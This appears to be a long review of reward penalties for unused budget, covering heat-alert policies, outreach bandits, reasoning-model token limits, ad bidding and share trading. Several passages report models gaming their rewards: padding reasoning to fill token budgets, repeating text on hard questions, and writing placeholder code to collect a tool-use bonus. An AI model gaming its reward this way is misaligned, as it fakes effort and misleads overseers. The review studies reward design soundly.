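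This built-in benefit makes the simulator a poor place to test a penalty. Suppose a policy reaches 30 September with one alert left. Issuing it prevents some admissions that day and cannot weaken later alerts, because the season is over. The coded reward is therefore higher if the policy issues the alert, however cool the day. Fatigue could make it slightly better to hold back a few alerts when many remain, but the best policy would usually use nearly all of them. A designer who tried the penalty here would probably conclude that it was safe.

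The same assumption makes using the budget look more important than picking good days. Compared with issuing no alerts, random alerts prevented about 98 per cent as many admissions as the best learned policy. If these figures were right, a health department would have good reason to worry about unused alerts. But the model could not have found that alerts do no good, whatever the data showed. Considine and colleagues note that studies of real heat alerts have had mixed results.

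The size of the budget was also the best predictor of whether learned policies improved on the Weather Service, with improvement less likely in counties that had more alerts to issue. Considine and colleagues suggest that, under their assumption that additional alerts never hurt, choosing the right days matters less in those counties.

### What a penalty might do in a cool summer

The study does not cover summers when the budget allowed more alerts than were needed. Each budget matched the number of alerts the Weather Service had issued, so a cool summer would usually have had a small budget. Considine and colleagues left the question of how many alerts to allow to future work, and suggested that an agency could start from what its resources allow, such as how often it can open its cooling centres.

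The situation might be different for an agency that fixes its budget in spring, though this is an inference from the mechanism, not a result of the study. Suppose the budget is ten alerts, the summer has no dangerous days, and the penalty for each unused alert is larger than the harm of a needless one. A policy that doesn't discount would keep its alerts as long as a hot day might still come. If a needless alert did the same harm on any day, the policy could then issue all ten from 21 to 30 September.

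Alert fatigue would make this worse. Residents who received ten warnings about mild weather in late September might ignore the first one the following June, and the simulator cannot capture this because it starts every summer afresh on 1 May. Its state includes the number of alerts in the past 14 days, so a needless alert in July can weaken an important one a week later, but needless alerts in late September have no later alerts to weaken. The penalty would therefore push needless alerts towards the end of the season, where the coded reward counts the least harm.

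The hot-day restriction would prevent some wasted alerts. If no day passes the threshold, the policy cannot issue an alert and incurs the penalty regardless. But a threshold at the 50th percentile, the lowest that Considine and colleagues tried, would allow alerts on about 76 days in an average summer, so the policy could still easily waste ten alerts on ordinary days.

### Later work on the simulator, and a charge for idle devices

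Tec, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning*, used the same simulator to test a policy that explains its decisions. Each day, a language model proposes five rules for using the remaining alerts. A small trained network picks one, and the language model applies it and writes the explanation. One example rule is to issue an alert when the heat index is above 105 °F if at least three alerts remain.

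The method earned more reward on the heat-alert task after 2,000 training steps than PPO, another standard algorithm, did after 100,000. The comparison rests on three training runs per method, and results on this task varied a lot. Tec and colleagues attribute PPO's difficulties to the budget limit and exploration, in line with the earlier study. In summarizing the task, they mention a penalty for issuing an alert "when on budget". This most likely means after the budget has run out, which would make it a penalty for overspending.

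They also tested the method on a problem with something closer to an unused-budget penalty. A hospital has a limited number of wireless devices for monitoring mothers after childbirth. When a new patient arrives, the policy decides which current patient should give up a device. The reward falls if the policy takes a device from a patient still under care when other devices are free.

This penalty on idle equipment is much narrower than a penalty on every unused unit, because it applies only when a patient loses a device for no reason. If every patient who needs monitoring already has a device, the spare devices incur no penalty, so the policy has no incentive to put them on people who don't need them. A designer worried about unused resources could likewise penalise only the cases in which someone who needs a resource goes without it.

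Tec and colleagues do not report how the policy behaves without the charge, and Considine and colleagues did not include one, so neither study can show how an explicit penalty affects a health policy. A bridge-maintenance study and a glucose-control experiment, both covered in later sections, bear more directly on that question.

### Choosing whom to contact

An outreach programme has to choose whom to contact as well as when. A clinic might have ten patients in long-term treatment but only enough staff for one call a day. Researchers often treat this as a restless bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, whose rewards are uncertain. Here each patient is an arm, and the problem is "restless" because a patient's condition can change whether or not anyone calls.

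The budget rule can take several forms:

- Exactly K: staff must make K calls in every round.
- At most K: staff may make fewer, but they lose any calls they don't use.
- Flexible: staff may make up to F × K calls over F rounds and divide them as they like.

Suppose staff have a budget of K = 1 call per day, nobody is at risk of dropping out on Monday, and two patients are at risk on Tuesday. An at-risk patient stays in treatment if called and otherwise drops out with probability 0.6. Under "exactly one", staff make an unneeded call on Monday and can call only one patient on Tuesday, so they lose 0.6 patients on average. Under "at most one", they save the effort of Monday's call but still lose 0.6 patients on average. With a flexible budget, they move Monday's call to Tuesday and keep both patients in treatment.

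The "exactly K" rule has the same effect as penalizing each unused call, every round, so heavily that leaving one unused is never worthwhile. If calls are free and never do harm, the best possible result is the same as under "at most K". The rule leads to worse results when a call annoys the patient, takes up staff time that has another use, or makes later calls less effective.

*Flexible Budget Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) reports how much planners can gain by moving calls between rounds. In one simulation, each of ten people is safe, at risk or permanently out of the programme. The programme earns a point per round for each person still in it, and planners can make an average of one intervention per round for 30 rounds. Letting them move interventions between rounds within a five-round window raised the total reward by up to 23.6 per cent over a fixed budget of one per round.

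The flexible planner mostly used between zero and two interventions per round, leaving the usual allotment unused in some rounds to do more in others. A penalty on every round with no intervention would have punished that saving. A penalty only on the budget left at the end of the window would have allowed it, but could still have encouraged waste when few people were at risk.

The second simulation has only a good and a bad state and lasts six rounds. Flexible windows of two, three and six rounds raised the reward by 6.7, 5.7 and 11.3 per cent respectively, so a longer window did not always give a bigger gain, at least with this approximate planning method. An intervention always puts the person in the good state for the next round, so no call can do harm. The heat-alert simulator has the same limitation, which would make forcing the planner to use every call look harmless.

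Both populations are invented. The comparison is between fixed and flexible upper limits, so it does not directly estimate the harm from requiring exactly K calls.

### What a unit held back can still do

Waiting can also give a planner time to learn. A clinic that tries a new text message on Monday may not know until Thursday whether it worked. If it has to use its whole budget by Wednesday, it spends the rest before it finds out. *Planned Restlessness* (Guha, 2026) analyses such problems, where results arrive late and budgets cap how often a planner may use each option. In its model, waiting earns nothing and uses no budget, but it gives the results of earlier choices time to arrive.

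Guha also describes early exhaustion, in which an option can look so attractive in one episode that the learner uses up its remaining budget, leaving nothing for later episodes where it could have earned or learned more. A cap on each episode limits this. In Guha's example with budgets and caps, a common method that favours whatever currently looks best loses at least one twelfth of a point per step on average, when a step can earn at most one point. The method loses this much even when it starts with accurate information about how the quality of the options varies between episodes.

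Some resources become available again after use. *Prescriptive Process Monitoring Under Resource Constraints* (Shoush and Dumas, 2023) considers staff who step in when a business case seems to be going wrong, such as a loan officer who prepares a second offer for a hesitant applicant. The officer is busy for a while and then free to take another case. Leaving such a resource idle differs from holding back a heat alert, because an officer's unused hour can't be saved for later, while an alert not issued in June can still be issued in August.

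Even so, leaving an officer idle can be right. Shoush and Dumas describe three free officers and three cases that need attention. Sending all three leaves nobody for a case that may arrive soon after and benefit more. They therefore give the policy the arrival rate of new cases and the number already open. A penalty on idle time would push the policy to send the third officer anyway, unless the designer could distinguish an officer held in reserve from one with nothing useful to do.

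## What happens when a language model is rewarded for using its whole thinking budget?

Several teams that train language models have used an explicit penalty for unused budget, which the health studies did not test. One team compared results with and without the penalty. In all these teams' work, the budget is a number of tokens, and each additional token of reasoning counts as an intervention.

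A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Longer working tends to improve accuracy on hard problems, but every token takes time and costs money, and models often write far more than a question needs. *SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model that produced 13 different solutions when asked for 2 + 3. A company might therefore allow a few hundred tokens for a quick reply and many thousands for a competition problem. A hard cap can cut the model off mid-argument, so researchers have tried to teach models to control the length of their working, using a reward that depends on how many tokens they use. Most of the models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

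### L1: hitting a token target exactly

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, add an instruction to each maths question, such as "Think for 2000 tokens." During training, they draw the target at random between 100 and 4,000. The first version of their model, L1-Exact, learns from this reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) − 0.0003 × |target − tokens written|

This is a two-sided unused-budget penalty with L = 0.0003 per token. With a target of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer after 500 tokens is 3,500 short, so it loses 1.05 points and scores −0.05. That is lower than the score of 0 for a wrong answer that uses exactly 4,000 tokens.

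That reversal is rare in training because it requires a correct answer to be more than 3,333 tokens short of the target. For a 500-token answer, only about 4 per cent of the random targets are high enough. The incentive to pad is much more common. If the target is 4,000 tokens, a model that has the answer after 500 can write another 3,500 and raise its score from −0.05 to 1. In the five-day alert example, the penalty changed the best policy only when L exceeded the harm of a needless alert. The reward here doesn't penalize needless tokens within the budget, so any L above zero makes filling the budget worthwhile, unless the extra writing might make the answer wrong.

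Aggarwal and Welleck intended the reward to push the model towards the target length even when fewer tokens would do. The prompt asks for a specific length, so reaching it is part of the task. If the user only wanted to set a limit, the extra tokens are wasted.

L1-Max, a second version for users who want a limit, is L1-Exact trained for 120 more steps with a different reward. A wrong answer now scores 0 at any length, and a correct one scores more if it is shorter, up to a maximum of 1. This removes the penalty for stopping early. The table compares the two versions at similar short lengths on four sets of competition maths problems.

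| Test | L1-Exact: tokens | L1-Exact: accuracy | L1-Max: tokens | L1-Max: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 880 | 9.2% | 858 | 11.9% |
| MATH | 583 | 70.6% | 541 | 78.3% |
| AMC | 801 | 49.7% | 757 | 55.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 770 | 35.5% | 722 | 38.5% |
| Average | 758 | 41.2% | 720 | 46.2% |

At larger budgets, L1-Exact scored about 1 point below a version of the same model trained without length targets. L1-Max matched that version and often beat L1-Exact with as few as half the tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that L1-Exact may use extra tokens on simpler problems, since it gives every problem the same budget. L1-Max's advantage is less consistent on the AIME, the hardest test. Without the short limit, it scored 27.3 per cent against 24.8 on the 2024 exam, but 21.5 against 22.5 on the 2025 exam.

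L1-Max also had more training than L1-Exact, so its gains may not come only from its different reward. As a partial check, Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1-Exact for another 500 steps with its original reward. Its output lengths became more consistent, but its accuracy at long lengths seemed to fall slightly. Extra training alone therefore probably doesn't explain L1-Max's gains. But the experiment can't separate the effect of removing the penalty for short answers from the effect of rewarding the model for using fewer tokens.

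The extra 500 steps also reduced the model's average miss on general-knowledge questions from about 41 per cent of the target length to about 24 per cent. The largest misses had been at long targets, where Aggarwal and Welleck consider the extra reasoning mostly unnecessary. If most of these misses were shortfalls, which seems likely, further training under the penalty taught the model to write more on questions where longer answers are of little use.

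### Softer charges for stopping early

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, charge much more for exceeding the budget than for falling short of it. They insert eight markers into the model's reasoning to show how much of the budget remains. A correct answer earns 0.7, the right format earns 0.15, and length earns up to another 0.15:

length reward = 0.15 × max(0, 1 − γ × ((B − tokens) / B)²)

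Here γ is 1 below the budget and 16 above it. A model that overruns the budget by a quarter loses the whole 0.15, while one that stops a quarter short loses less than 0.01. The model receives this part of the reward whether or not its answer is right.

Xia and colleagues' system, ACTS, uses the conditional penalty described in the first section, which applies to unused budget only when the answer is wrong. A small controller model chooses the next kind of step, such as checking a result or trying another approach, and a separate reasoning model carries it out. Xia and colleagues trained the controller with α at 0.5, so a wrong answer loses half a point if none of the budget was used, and proportionally less as more is used.

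The next table shows these rewards for a budget of 4,000 tokens, assuming that L1-Max uses the same rate of 0.0003 and that BudgetThinker's answers have the right format.

| Reward | Right, 500 tokens | Right, 4,000 tokens | Wrong, 500 tokens | Wrong, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-Exact | −0.05 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 |
| L1-Max | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| BudgetThinker | 0.89 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| ACTS | 1 | 1 | −0.44 | 0 |

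Under BudgetThinker and ACTS, a correct answer within the budget always scores higher than a wrong one, so neither has the reversal found in L1-Exact. BudgetThinker still adds 0.11 points to the reward when a 500-token answer is stretched to 4,000 tokens, whether the answer is right or wrong. ACTS adds 0.44 points for stretching a wrong answer and nothing for stretching a correct one.

Before reinforcement learning, Wen and colleagues trained the model on worked examples meant to prevent padding. They set each example's budget by rounding the length of its answer up to the next multiple of 50 tokens, so that the answer would normally end slightly under budget. But the gap is always less than 50 tokens, which is under 1 per cent of a 5,000-token budget. The examples never pair an easy question and a short answer with a large budget, which is the case where the incentive to pad is strongest.

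BudgetThinker scored 4.2 points higher on average than the original models on MATH-500 and AMC, and about the same on AIME. Wen and colleagues cut off all models at the budget, so some of the gain probably comes from finishing within the budget. They tested the system without the markers and without reinforcement learning, but not without the penalty for short answers, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

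SelfBudgeter, a model from Li and colleagues, sets its own token budget before it starts. Its length reward drops to the minimum if the number of tokens it uses differs from the budget by more than a set fraction α. Within this range, the length reward is highest at (1 − α) times the budget for a correct answer and (1 + α) times the budget for a wrong one. With an α of 0.1 and a budget of 1,000 tokens, these lengths would be 900 and 1,100 tokens.

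A model that keeps finishing early under this scheme doesn't have to pad its output, because it can announce a smaller budget next time. Li and colleagues encourage this by penalizing any budget longer than the original model's correct response to the same question. They don't apply this penalty to questions the original model got wrong.

On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of SelfBudgeter raised accuracy from 74.9 to 78.5 per cent and cut the average response from 5,327 to 2,327 tokens. L1-Max, which Li and colleagues retrained for comparison, scored 76.7 per cent with 1,753 tokens. These results are for whole systems, so they do not isolate the effect of the penalty for unused tokens.

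### Does the charge for unused tokens help?

To test their concern about early quitting, Xia and colleagues trained a second controller without the penalty for unused tokens. The table gives accuracy on the 2024 AIME, with the average token count in brackets. These counts include the controller's output and the final answer, so they can exceed the thinking budget.

| Thinking budget | Before reinforcement learning | Overspending penalty only | Both penalties |
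|---|---|---|---|
| 2,499 | 31.3% (3,248) | 31.3% (3,033) | 29.3% (3,366) |
| 4,998 | 38.0% (5,403) | 38.0% (4,549) | 42.7% (5,451) |
| 7,498 | 52.0% (7,238) | 42.7% (5,463) | 51.3% (6,711) |
| 9,997 | 56.7% (8,693) | 46.7% (5,550) | 60.0% (8,200) |
| 12,497 | 59.3% (10,174) | 42.0% (5,814) | 58.0% (10,012) |

With only the overspending penalty, the controller stopped at around 5,500 tokens regardless of its budget, which hurt accuracy. Adding the charge for unused tokens raised accuracy by 13 points at a budget of 9,997 tokens and by 16 points at 12,497. This is direct evidence that an unused-budget penalty can prevent harmful early stopping. The AIME has only 30 questions, and Xia and colleagues ran each five times, so differences of two or three points mean little, but these gains are much larger.

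The first column of results makes the benefit look less impressive. Before any reinforcement learning, the controller had learned only from examples, and it already did about as well as the final version. Reinforcement learning with the penalty for exceeding the budget taught it to stop too early, and the penalty for unused tokens mostly corrected this. A designer might have needed neither penalty, although the final controller did use slightly fewer tokens at the larger budgets.

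The penalty made no useful difference at the smallest budget, where the controller had little to leave unused. At the high end, raising the budget from 9,997 to 12,497 tokens increased use by about 1,800 tokens without improving accuracy. The penalty may not have caused this apparent padding, because the same budget increase raised the controller's use by a similar amount before reinforcement learning.

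The full system raised AIME accuracy from 51.3 to 60.0 per cent and used 37 per cent fewer tokens than the same 7-billion-parameter model reasoning freely. On the easier MATH-500, it used 57 per cent fewer tokens, but accuracy fell from 92.6 to 85.2 per cent. With a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, it used 20 to 37 per cent fewer tokens across five tests and lost 0.2 to 2.7 points of accuracy.

### What the model learns on questions it cannot solve

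The conditional penalty still encourages useless reasoning when a model has no chance of solving a question. The ACTS reward is −0.375 if the model stops after a quarter of its budget and 0 if it uses the whole budget, so the best policy is to keep reasoning to the end.

The training method makes this more serious. L1, BudgetThinker and ACTS all use GRPO, which generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When every answer is wrong, they all get the same score for correctness, so which ones are reinforced depends on the length term. The model then learns to use more of its budget under all of these rewards except L1-Max's.

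Because its penalty is conditional, ACTS avoids encouraging padding when every answer is correct and within budget. All the answers score 1, so the model learns nothing about length. L1-Exact and BudgetThinker instead reinforce the answers that come closest to filling the budget, so they teach the model to pad on easy questions as well as impossible ones.

Giving the length term a small weight may not help much. Standard GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. If the answers differ only in length, a term worth up to 0.15 points has the same influence as one worth up to 1. Xia and colleagues left out this division, so small differences in reward stay small.

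Even on questions that a model can often solve, the ACTS reward slightly favours using more tokens. A controller that is 90 per cent sure of its answer with half the budget left expects to lose 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 points by stopping. It gains nothing by saving tokens, so a perfect optimiser would almost always continue until no more than 10 per cent of the budget was left, when the penalty no longer applies. But at the largest budget tested, the trained controller used at most 80 per cent on average, perhaps because many of its initial training examples ended with up to 40 per cent of the budget left.

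Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, directly observed padding on hard questions. Their reward function rewards short correct answers more than long ones and penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones. The penalty for wrong answers was meant to make the model think longer when it was likely to fail. It closely resembles the conditional penalty in ACTS, with the model's maximum output length as the budget.

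Under a plain reward for correct answers, the model's reasoning had outgrown the 16,000 tokens available, and accuracy had collapsed. The new reward at first kept length and accuracy more stable. With enough training, however, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

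One response was to penalize repeated sequences of words. The penalty worked best when it was applied to the repeated tokens rather than the whole answer, so that the model could learn where it had gone wrong. Training with this penalty produced shorter reasoning and better results on later tests.

Yeo and colleagues also found that the pressure to write more was greatest when training accuracy was low, which led to more repetition and required a stronger repetition penalty. This fits the mechanism above, since a model that fails more often incurs the penalty for short wrong answers more often. But a repetition penalty removes only one kind of padding, and a model could still fill its budget with unneeded checks that never repeat the same words.

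An unconditional reward for length had a worse result. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) gave a correct answer 1 point and a wrong one −1, then added the fraction of the maximum length that the answer used. Rewarding each token this way has the same effect as a linear penalty on unused tokens. It lengthened answers more than any other method they tried, but accuracy fell.

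Part of that fall came from answers that reached the length limit before they finished, so it does not measure the harm of padding alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning is "a consequence, not a cause" of better performance. Their finding is a reason not to reward a visible feature of successful training, such as growing length.

### Bonuses for using tools

Some models can also call tools while they reason, for example by writing code that crops an image or does a calculation. Designers sometimes reward tool calls because the model otherwise ignores the tools. A bonus for making at least one call works like a threshold penalty for making none.

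Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyesV2*, first trained a model to answer questions about images with no bonus for writing code. It wrote some faulty code early on and then stopped writing code. When they added the bonus, the model began to write programs that ran. Later in training, it settled on exactly one block of code per question, usually containing only placeholder comments.

The bonus only appeared to fix the inaction. The model made exactly one tool call for every question, so its tool use would have looked perfect by call count. Hong and colleagues concluded that the model needed to see worked examples of useful code before reinforcement learning, and they rewarded only accuracy and format in the final system.

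Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CodeDance*, warn that rewarding every successful tool call can lead a model to make many pointless calls on easy problems. They tested the earlier type of tool bonus on seven sets of image and maths questions. It lowered average accuracy to 65.6 per cent, from 66.8 per cent when only accuracy and format were rewarded. Accuracy rose from 84.8 to 86.4 per cent on one test that involves searching for details in images, but fell from 89.0 to 83.1 per cent on one that involves counting objects.

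Their replacement varies the bonus with how often the model solves the question. The multiplier is 0.68 when every attempt fails, 0.30 when half succeed and −0.08 when all succeed, so using tools on questions it always solves slightly reduces the model's reward. They also penalise code that fails to run. The full method averaged about 68.1 per cent on the same seven tests.

However, a wrong answer still earns half the bonus if its code runs, so a model that fails every attempt at a question can earn 0.34 points for code that contributes nothing. ACTS leaves a similar incentive, because a model that cannot solve a question can also earn points there for work that doesn't help solve it.

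*S1-VL* (2026) describes the opposite mistake. Its designers gave the model a perfect tool score when it made no calls, and the model learned never to use a tool. They changed the reward so that no calls received 0, one call received full marks and further calls received less, and they added a bonus for making at least one call. The model stopped abandoning its tools, but the new reward also rewards a call on questions that need none. The behaviour Hong and colleagues saw is a reason to check what such calls contain.

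### A student project on time budgets

In *Interoception*, a 2026 student project for a Stanford course, Singh set the thinking budget in seconds instead of tokens. Singh trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target number. Each puzzle had a time limit of 1 to 40 seconds, and the prompt kept the model informed of the time remaining. Before training, the model solved 15 per cent of the puzzles and already took longer when it had more time (the correlation between time used and time allowed was 0.79).

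One of Singh's rewards gave 1 point for a correct answer and a bonus of up to 0.3, which was highest for stopping exactly on time. A model that stopped at half the allotted time lost nearly all of this bonus, so the reward penalized unused time. Singh also tried rewards that penalized only lateness, a reward for correctness alone, and training in two stages.

The resulting policies fell into two groups. Some matched their time limits closely, with correlations of about 0.9, but solved only 17 to 21 per cent of the puzzles. The others solved between about a quarter and just over half of the puzzles, but the time they took was almost unrelated to their time limits.

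This is weak evidence about the effect of penalising unused time. A reward that penalised only lateness also produced good timing (a correlation of 0.90) and low accuracy (17 per cent). The more accurate policies took more time. The one rewarded only for correctness used, on average, more than four times its limit and gave no answer to 42 per cent of the puzzles. Singh ran each setting once and warns that chance may have decided which group a policy ended up in. Still, the project suggests that a timing reward strong enough to control behaviour can interfere with learning to solve the task.

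### Are the extra tokens padding or useful checking?

Counting words such as "wait" or "verify" doesn't reliably show whether a model is checking its work, because it can write "let me verify" and then copy out the same line. Aggarwal and Welleck found that words associated with self-correction made up about twice as large a share of L1's output at 4,096 tokens as at 512. They see this as a sign of more thorough checking, which may be right.

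In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded the model directly for using words like "wait", "verify" and "alternatively", up to 20 times per answer. Unlike their other ways of encouraging length, this did not noticeably reduce accuracy. But after training on such a reward, the number of these words would no longer be good evidence that the model was checking its work.

Chen and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3,295 tokens for correct answers on the MATH test and 14,442 for incorrect ones. The extra tokens didn't necessarily cause the errors, because harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

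Experiments are more informative when they change the reward or the budget but keep the questions the same. In the ACTS test with a budget of 9,997 tokens, the penalty for unused tokens added about 2,650 tokens per question and raised accuracy by 13 points, so many of those tokens must have been useful. L1-Max, by contrast, sometimes beat L1-Exact with half the tokens, so in those cases much of L1-Exact's output was probably unnecessary.

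BudgetThinker's results also suggest diminishing returns. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 84.8 per cent with a budget of 4,000 tokens and 87.4 per cent with 10,000. Wen and colleagues describe the model as using its full budget effectively. If it did use most of the additional 6,000 tokens on each question, the extra thinking produced fewer than three more correct answers per hundred questions.

Reading the reasoning can show what the extra tokens did in a particular case. Aggarwal and Welleck print two attempts at the same problem. With a target of 512 tokens, L1-Exact added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600 instead of 291,600, which led to a wrong final answer of 625.6. With a target of 3,600 tokens, it did the sum correctly and reached the right answer, 540. This is only one example, chosen to illustrate the benefit of the longer attempt.

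More checking can also make answers worse. Xia and colleagues describe a case in which a model reasoning freely found the correct answer, made an error while verifying it, and settled on a wrong one. When they gave the controller of a weaker model three times the budget on science questions, the share of steps spent exploring other approaches rose from 25 to 42 per cent. These steps used up budget on new ideas rather than obvious filler, but the weaker model could not follow the ideas through coherently, so its accuracy fell slightly at the largest budgets.

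## When is unspent budget a real failure? Evidence from advertising, share trading and public agencies

A penalty for leftover units can represent a real loss, provided its size is right, when the budget has to be used by a deadline. A film studio that advertises before a Friday opening loses something if a third of the money is still there on Saturday. A trader who has to sell a block of shares by the close has a similar problem if some are left afterwards. By contrast, nobody loses anything when a language model answers correctly and leaves half its tokens unused.

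### How automated bidding spends a budget

When someone opens a web page, an auction decides which ad appears, usually within half a second. Advertisers can't enter thousands of these auctions by hand, so they give a platform a budget and a goal, such as getting as many clicks as possible, and a program bids for them. The bidder that Wu and colleagues trained offers v/λ for each ad slot, where v is the slot's predicted value and λ is a scaling factor shared by all slots. If λ is too high, the bids are too low and money is left over, while a λ that is too low makes the money run out early, so the bidder misses better slots later in the day. The best λ depends on rivals' future bids, which nobody knows at the start of the day.

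Budget pacing means adjusting bids so that the money lasts through the campaign. One rule that Wu and colleagues tested multiplies each bid by the share of the budget left divided by the share of the time left. With 80 per cent of the budget and half the day left, bids rise by 60 per cent. With 40 per cent of the budget and 5 per cent of the day left, they become eight times as high. The rule can therefore cause a rush of spending at the deadline, even though it has no penalty for leftover money.

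Other systems put a price on the budget itself. Wang and Jiang (2026), in *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity*, study auctions in which the winner pays its own bid. Their method is built around choosing the bid x that maximises

(v − (1 + μ)x) · G(x)

where G(x) is the probability that x wins and μ is the shadow price of the budget. The bidding method in *Guiding the Recommender* (2026) also uses a shadow price, which falls when spending is too slow, so that bids go up. In its simulations, spending rose steadily and ended close to the total budget.

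Since μ cannot fall below zero, the bidder never gains by paying more than a slot is worth. A penalty of L per unspent dollar would act like a negative shadow price, and the bidder would gain by winning at any price below v/(1 − L). It would pay up to 1.25 times the slot's value if L were 0.2, and any price if L were 1 or more.

### What an underspent campaign loses

Wu and colleagues' experiments give an idea of how much value a bidder can lose by bidding too low. They grouped 500 campaigns by how far the starting λ was from the best λ for that day. When λ was at least 2.6 times the best λ, which made bids too low, a bidder that never changed it captured 29 per cent of the achievable value. The same bidder captured 44 per cent when λ was less than a fifth of the best λ, which made bids far too high.

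The pacing rule raised the figure from 29 per cent to 67 per cent, and the learned bidder raised it to 90 per cent. Neither used a penalty for unspent money. The measure counts predicted clicks and gives no credit for savings, so it suits an advertiser who has committed the whole budget but overstates the loss for one who would like the unspent money back.

The learned bidder needed a special reward to do this well. The version described earlier, which spent too fast because its reward counted only the slots it had just won, reached 0.418 of the best achievable result. Wu and colleagues call this problem the reward design trap. Their replacement scores each action by the highest total value of any whole day in which the bidder took that action in that situation. An action that leads to an empty budget by noon therefore no longer scores well just because the first 15 minutes went well. With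 this reward, the bidder reached 0.893.

They proved that the replacement leaves the best policy unchanged if the environment is deterministic and always starts in the same state, which is not true of live auctions. They avoided the usual remedy, a penalty factor on spending, because finding the right factor takes a lot of time. As with the heat alerts, a penalty for unused budget would not have stopped the early spending.

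### How recent bidding systems treat underspending

Recent work mostly handles underspending by changing when the money can be spent. Google Ads can use money left over from a quiet day later in the month. It may spend up to twice an advertiser's daily budget on a busy day, as long as the month's total stays within 30.4 times the daily budget. An advertiser with a budget of $100 a day could therefore pay $200 on one day but no more than $3,040 in a month.

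In *The Power of Flexible Budgets in Adwords*, Kang and Udwani (2026) work out what this flexibility can guarantee in the worst case. They compare an algorithm that sees searches one at a time with a planner who knows them all in advance but must keep to the daily budget. With rigid daily budgets, the algorithm can guarantee about 63 per cent of the planner's total spending. With Google's rule and a 30-day month, their algorithm guarantees at least 76 per cent. But a direct extension of the standard algorithm gained nothing from the flexibility, because it could use up one advertiser's monthly budget in the first few days.

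Leftover money can also result from a sensible decision. *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the "spend-or-save" dilemma, in which a learner with a fixed budget cannot tell whether better opportunities will come later. Suppose the budget covers half the rounds, and one adviser spends it all in the first half while another spends it all in the second. No algorithm can reliably match the better adviser, and in the worst case its loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A bidder that saves for the evening will have money left if the evening's opportunities turn out to be poor, even if saving was the right choice given what it knew.

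The Pinterest bidder comes closest to an unused-budget penalty because it gives budget use more weight as a campaign nears its end. In a seven-day live test, Zhou and colleagues found that it cut the cost per click by a statistically significant 0.25 per cent across all campaigns, with no change in revenue. Among campaigns that ended during the test, spending rose by 0.43 per cent but clicks rose by only 0.25 per cent. If these estimates are right, the extra clicks cost about 1.7 times as much as the average click.

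One would expect this from pressure to spend near a deadline, but the differences are small and could be noise. The system's results look better over the two months after the launch, when campaigns in their last week used 0.60 per cent more of their budgets than a comparison group and still paid 0.72 per cent less per click. The comparison group was small, and Zhou and colleagues ran no statistical test on these figures.

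They also used logged data to compare three ways of increasing the pressure over a campaign's last week:

| How the emphasis moves to spending | Revenue | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|
| Abruptly, at the very end | −1.11% | −1.23% |
| Gradually, in a straight line | +0.05% | −0.34% |
| Along an S-shaped curve | +1.41% | +0.49% |

With the abrupt switch, clicks were cheap for most of the week, but spending fell behind and could not catch up at the end. The S-shaped curve led to more spending and a higher cost per click. Pinterest chose the straight line, the only one of the three that cut costs without losing revenue.

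Revenue here is the money that advertisers spend, so an expensive click on the final day is good for the platform even when the advertiser would rather have kept the money. Kang and Udwani's algorithm likewise aims to maximise total spending across advertisers.

None of these bidders faces a fixed penalty for each dollar left at the end, so their results cannot show what such a penalty would do by itself. Share trading routinely uses this kind of penalty.

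### Shares left over at the deadline

Trading a large order quickly is expensive because it moves the price, but trading slowly is risky because the price may move for other reasons. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) describes this trade-off and notes that designers may add a penalty for failing to finish on time. Without that penalty or some other rule for the untraded shares, a program could keep its costs down by trading very little.

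In *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent has 30 minutes to buy 20,000 shares and can place an order every second. It loses 5 points for each share it has not bought by the end and 5 for each share it buys beyond the target. This is the two-sided penalty from the first section with L = 5. Ignoring the reward's other terms, an agent that is still short in the final second does better to buy the missing shares at any price up to 5 above the starting price than to leave them unbought.

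The charge affects earlier decisions too. Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Execution under Dynamic Fees in a Closed-Loop DEX Simulator*, simulates a trader who has to complete an order on two automated cryptocurrency markets. One benchmark policy compares the cost of trading now with an urgency charge on whatever it postpones:

κ · ρ · S · R / ℓ

Here ρ is the end charge as a fraction of the price, S is the current price, R is the amount still to trade, ℓ is the number of decisions left after this one, and κ is a tuning factor. At the last decision the charge is ρSR. Suppose ρ is 1 per cent and κ is 1. With ten decisions left after this one, the policy will pay up to 0.1 per cent extra to trade a unit now. With two left it will pay up to 0.5 per cent, and at the last decision up to 1 per cent. Doubling ρ doubles all of these limits unless the designer retunes κ.

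An invented example shows how much a charge of the wrong size can cost. A trader has one lot of shares and three chances to sell it. Each time, the best offer is equally likely to be $1 or $5 below the market value. If the lot is still unsold at the end, disposing of it the next morning really costs $3. The table shows the best policy under three charges for ending with the lot unsold.

| End charge | Sold at first two chances | Sold at last chance | Left over | Average real cost |
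|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | $3.00 |
| $3 | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% | $1.25 |
| $10 | 75% | 25% | 0% | $1.50 |

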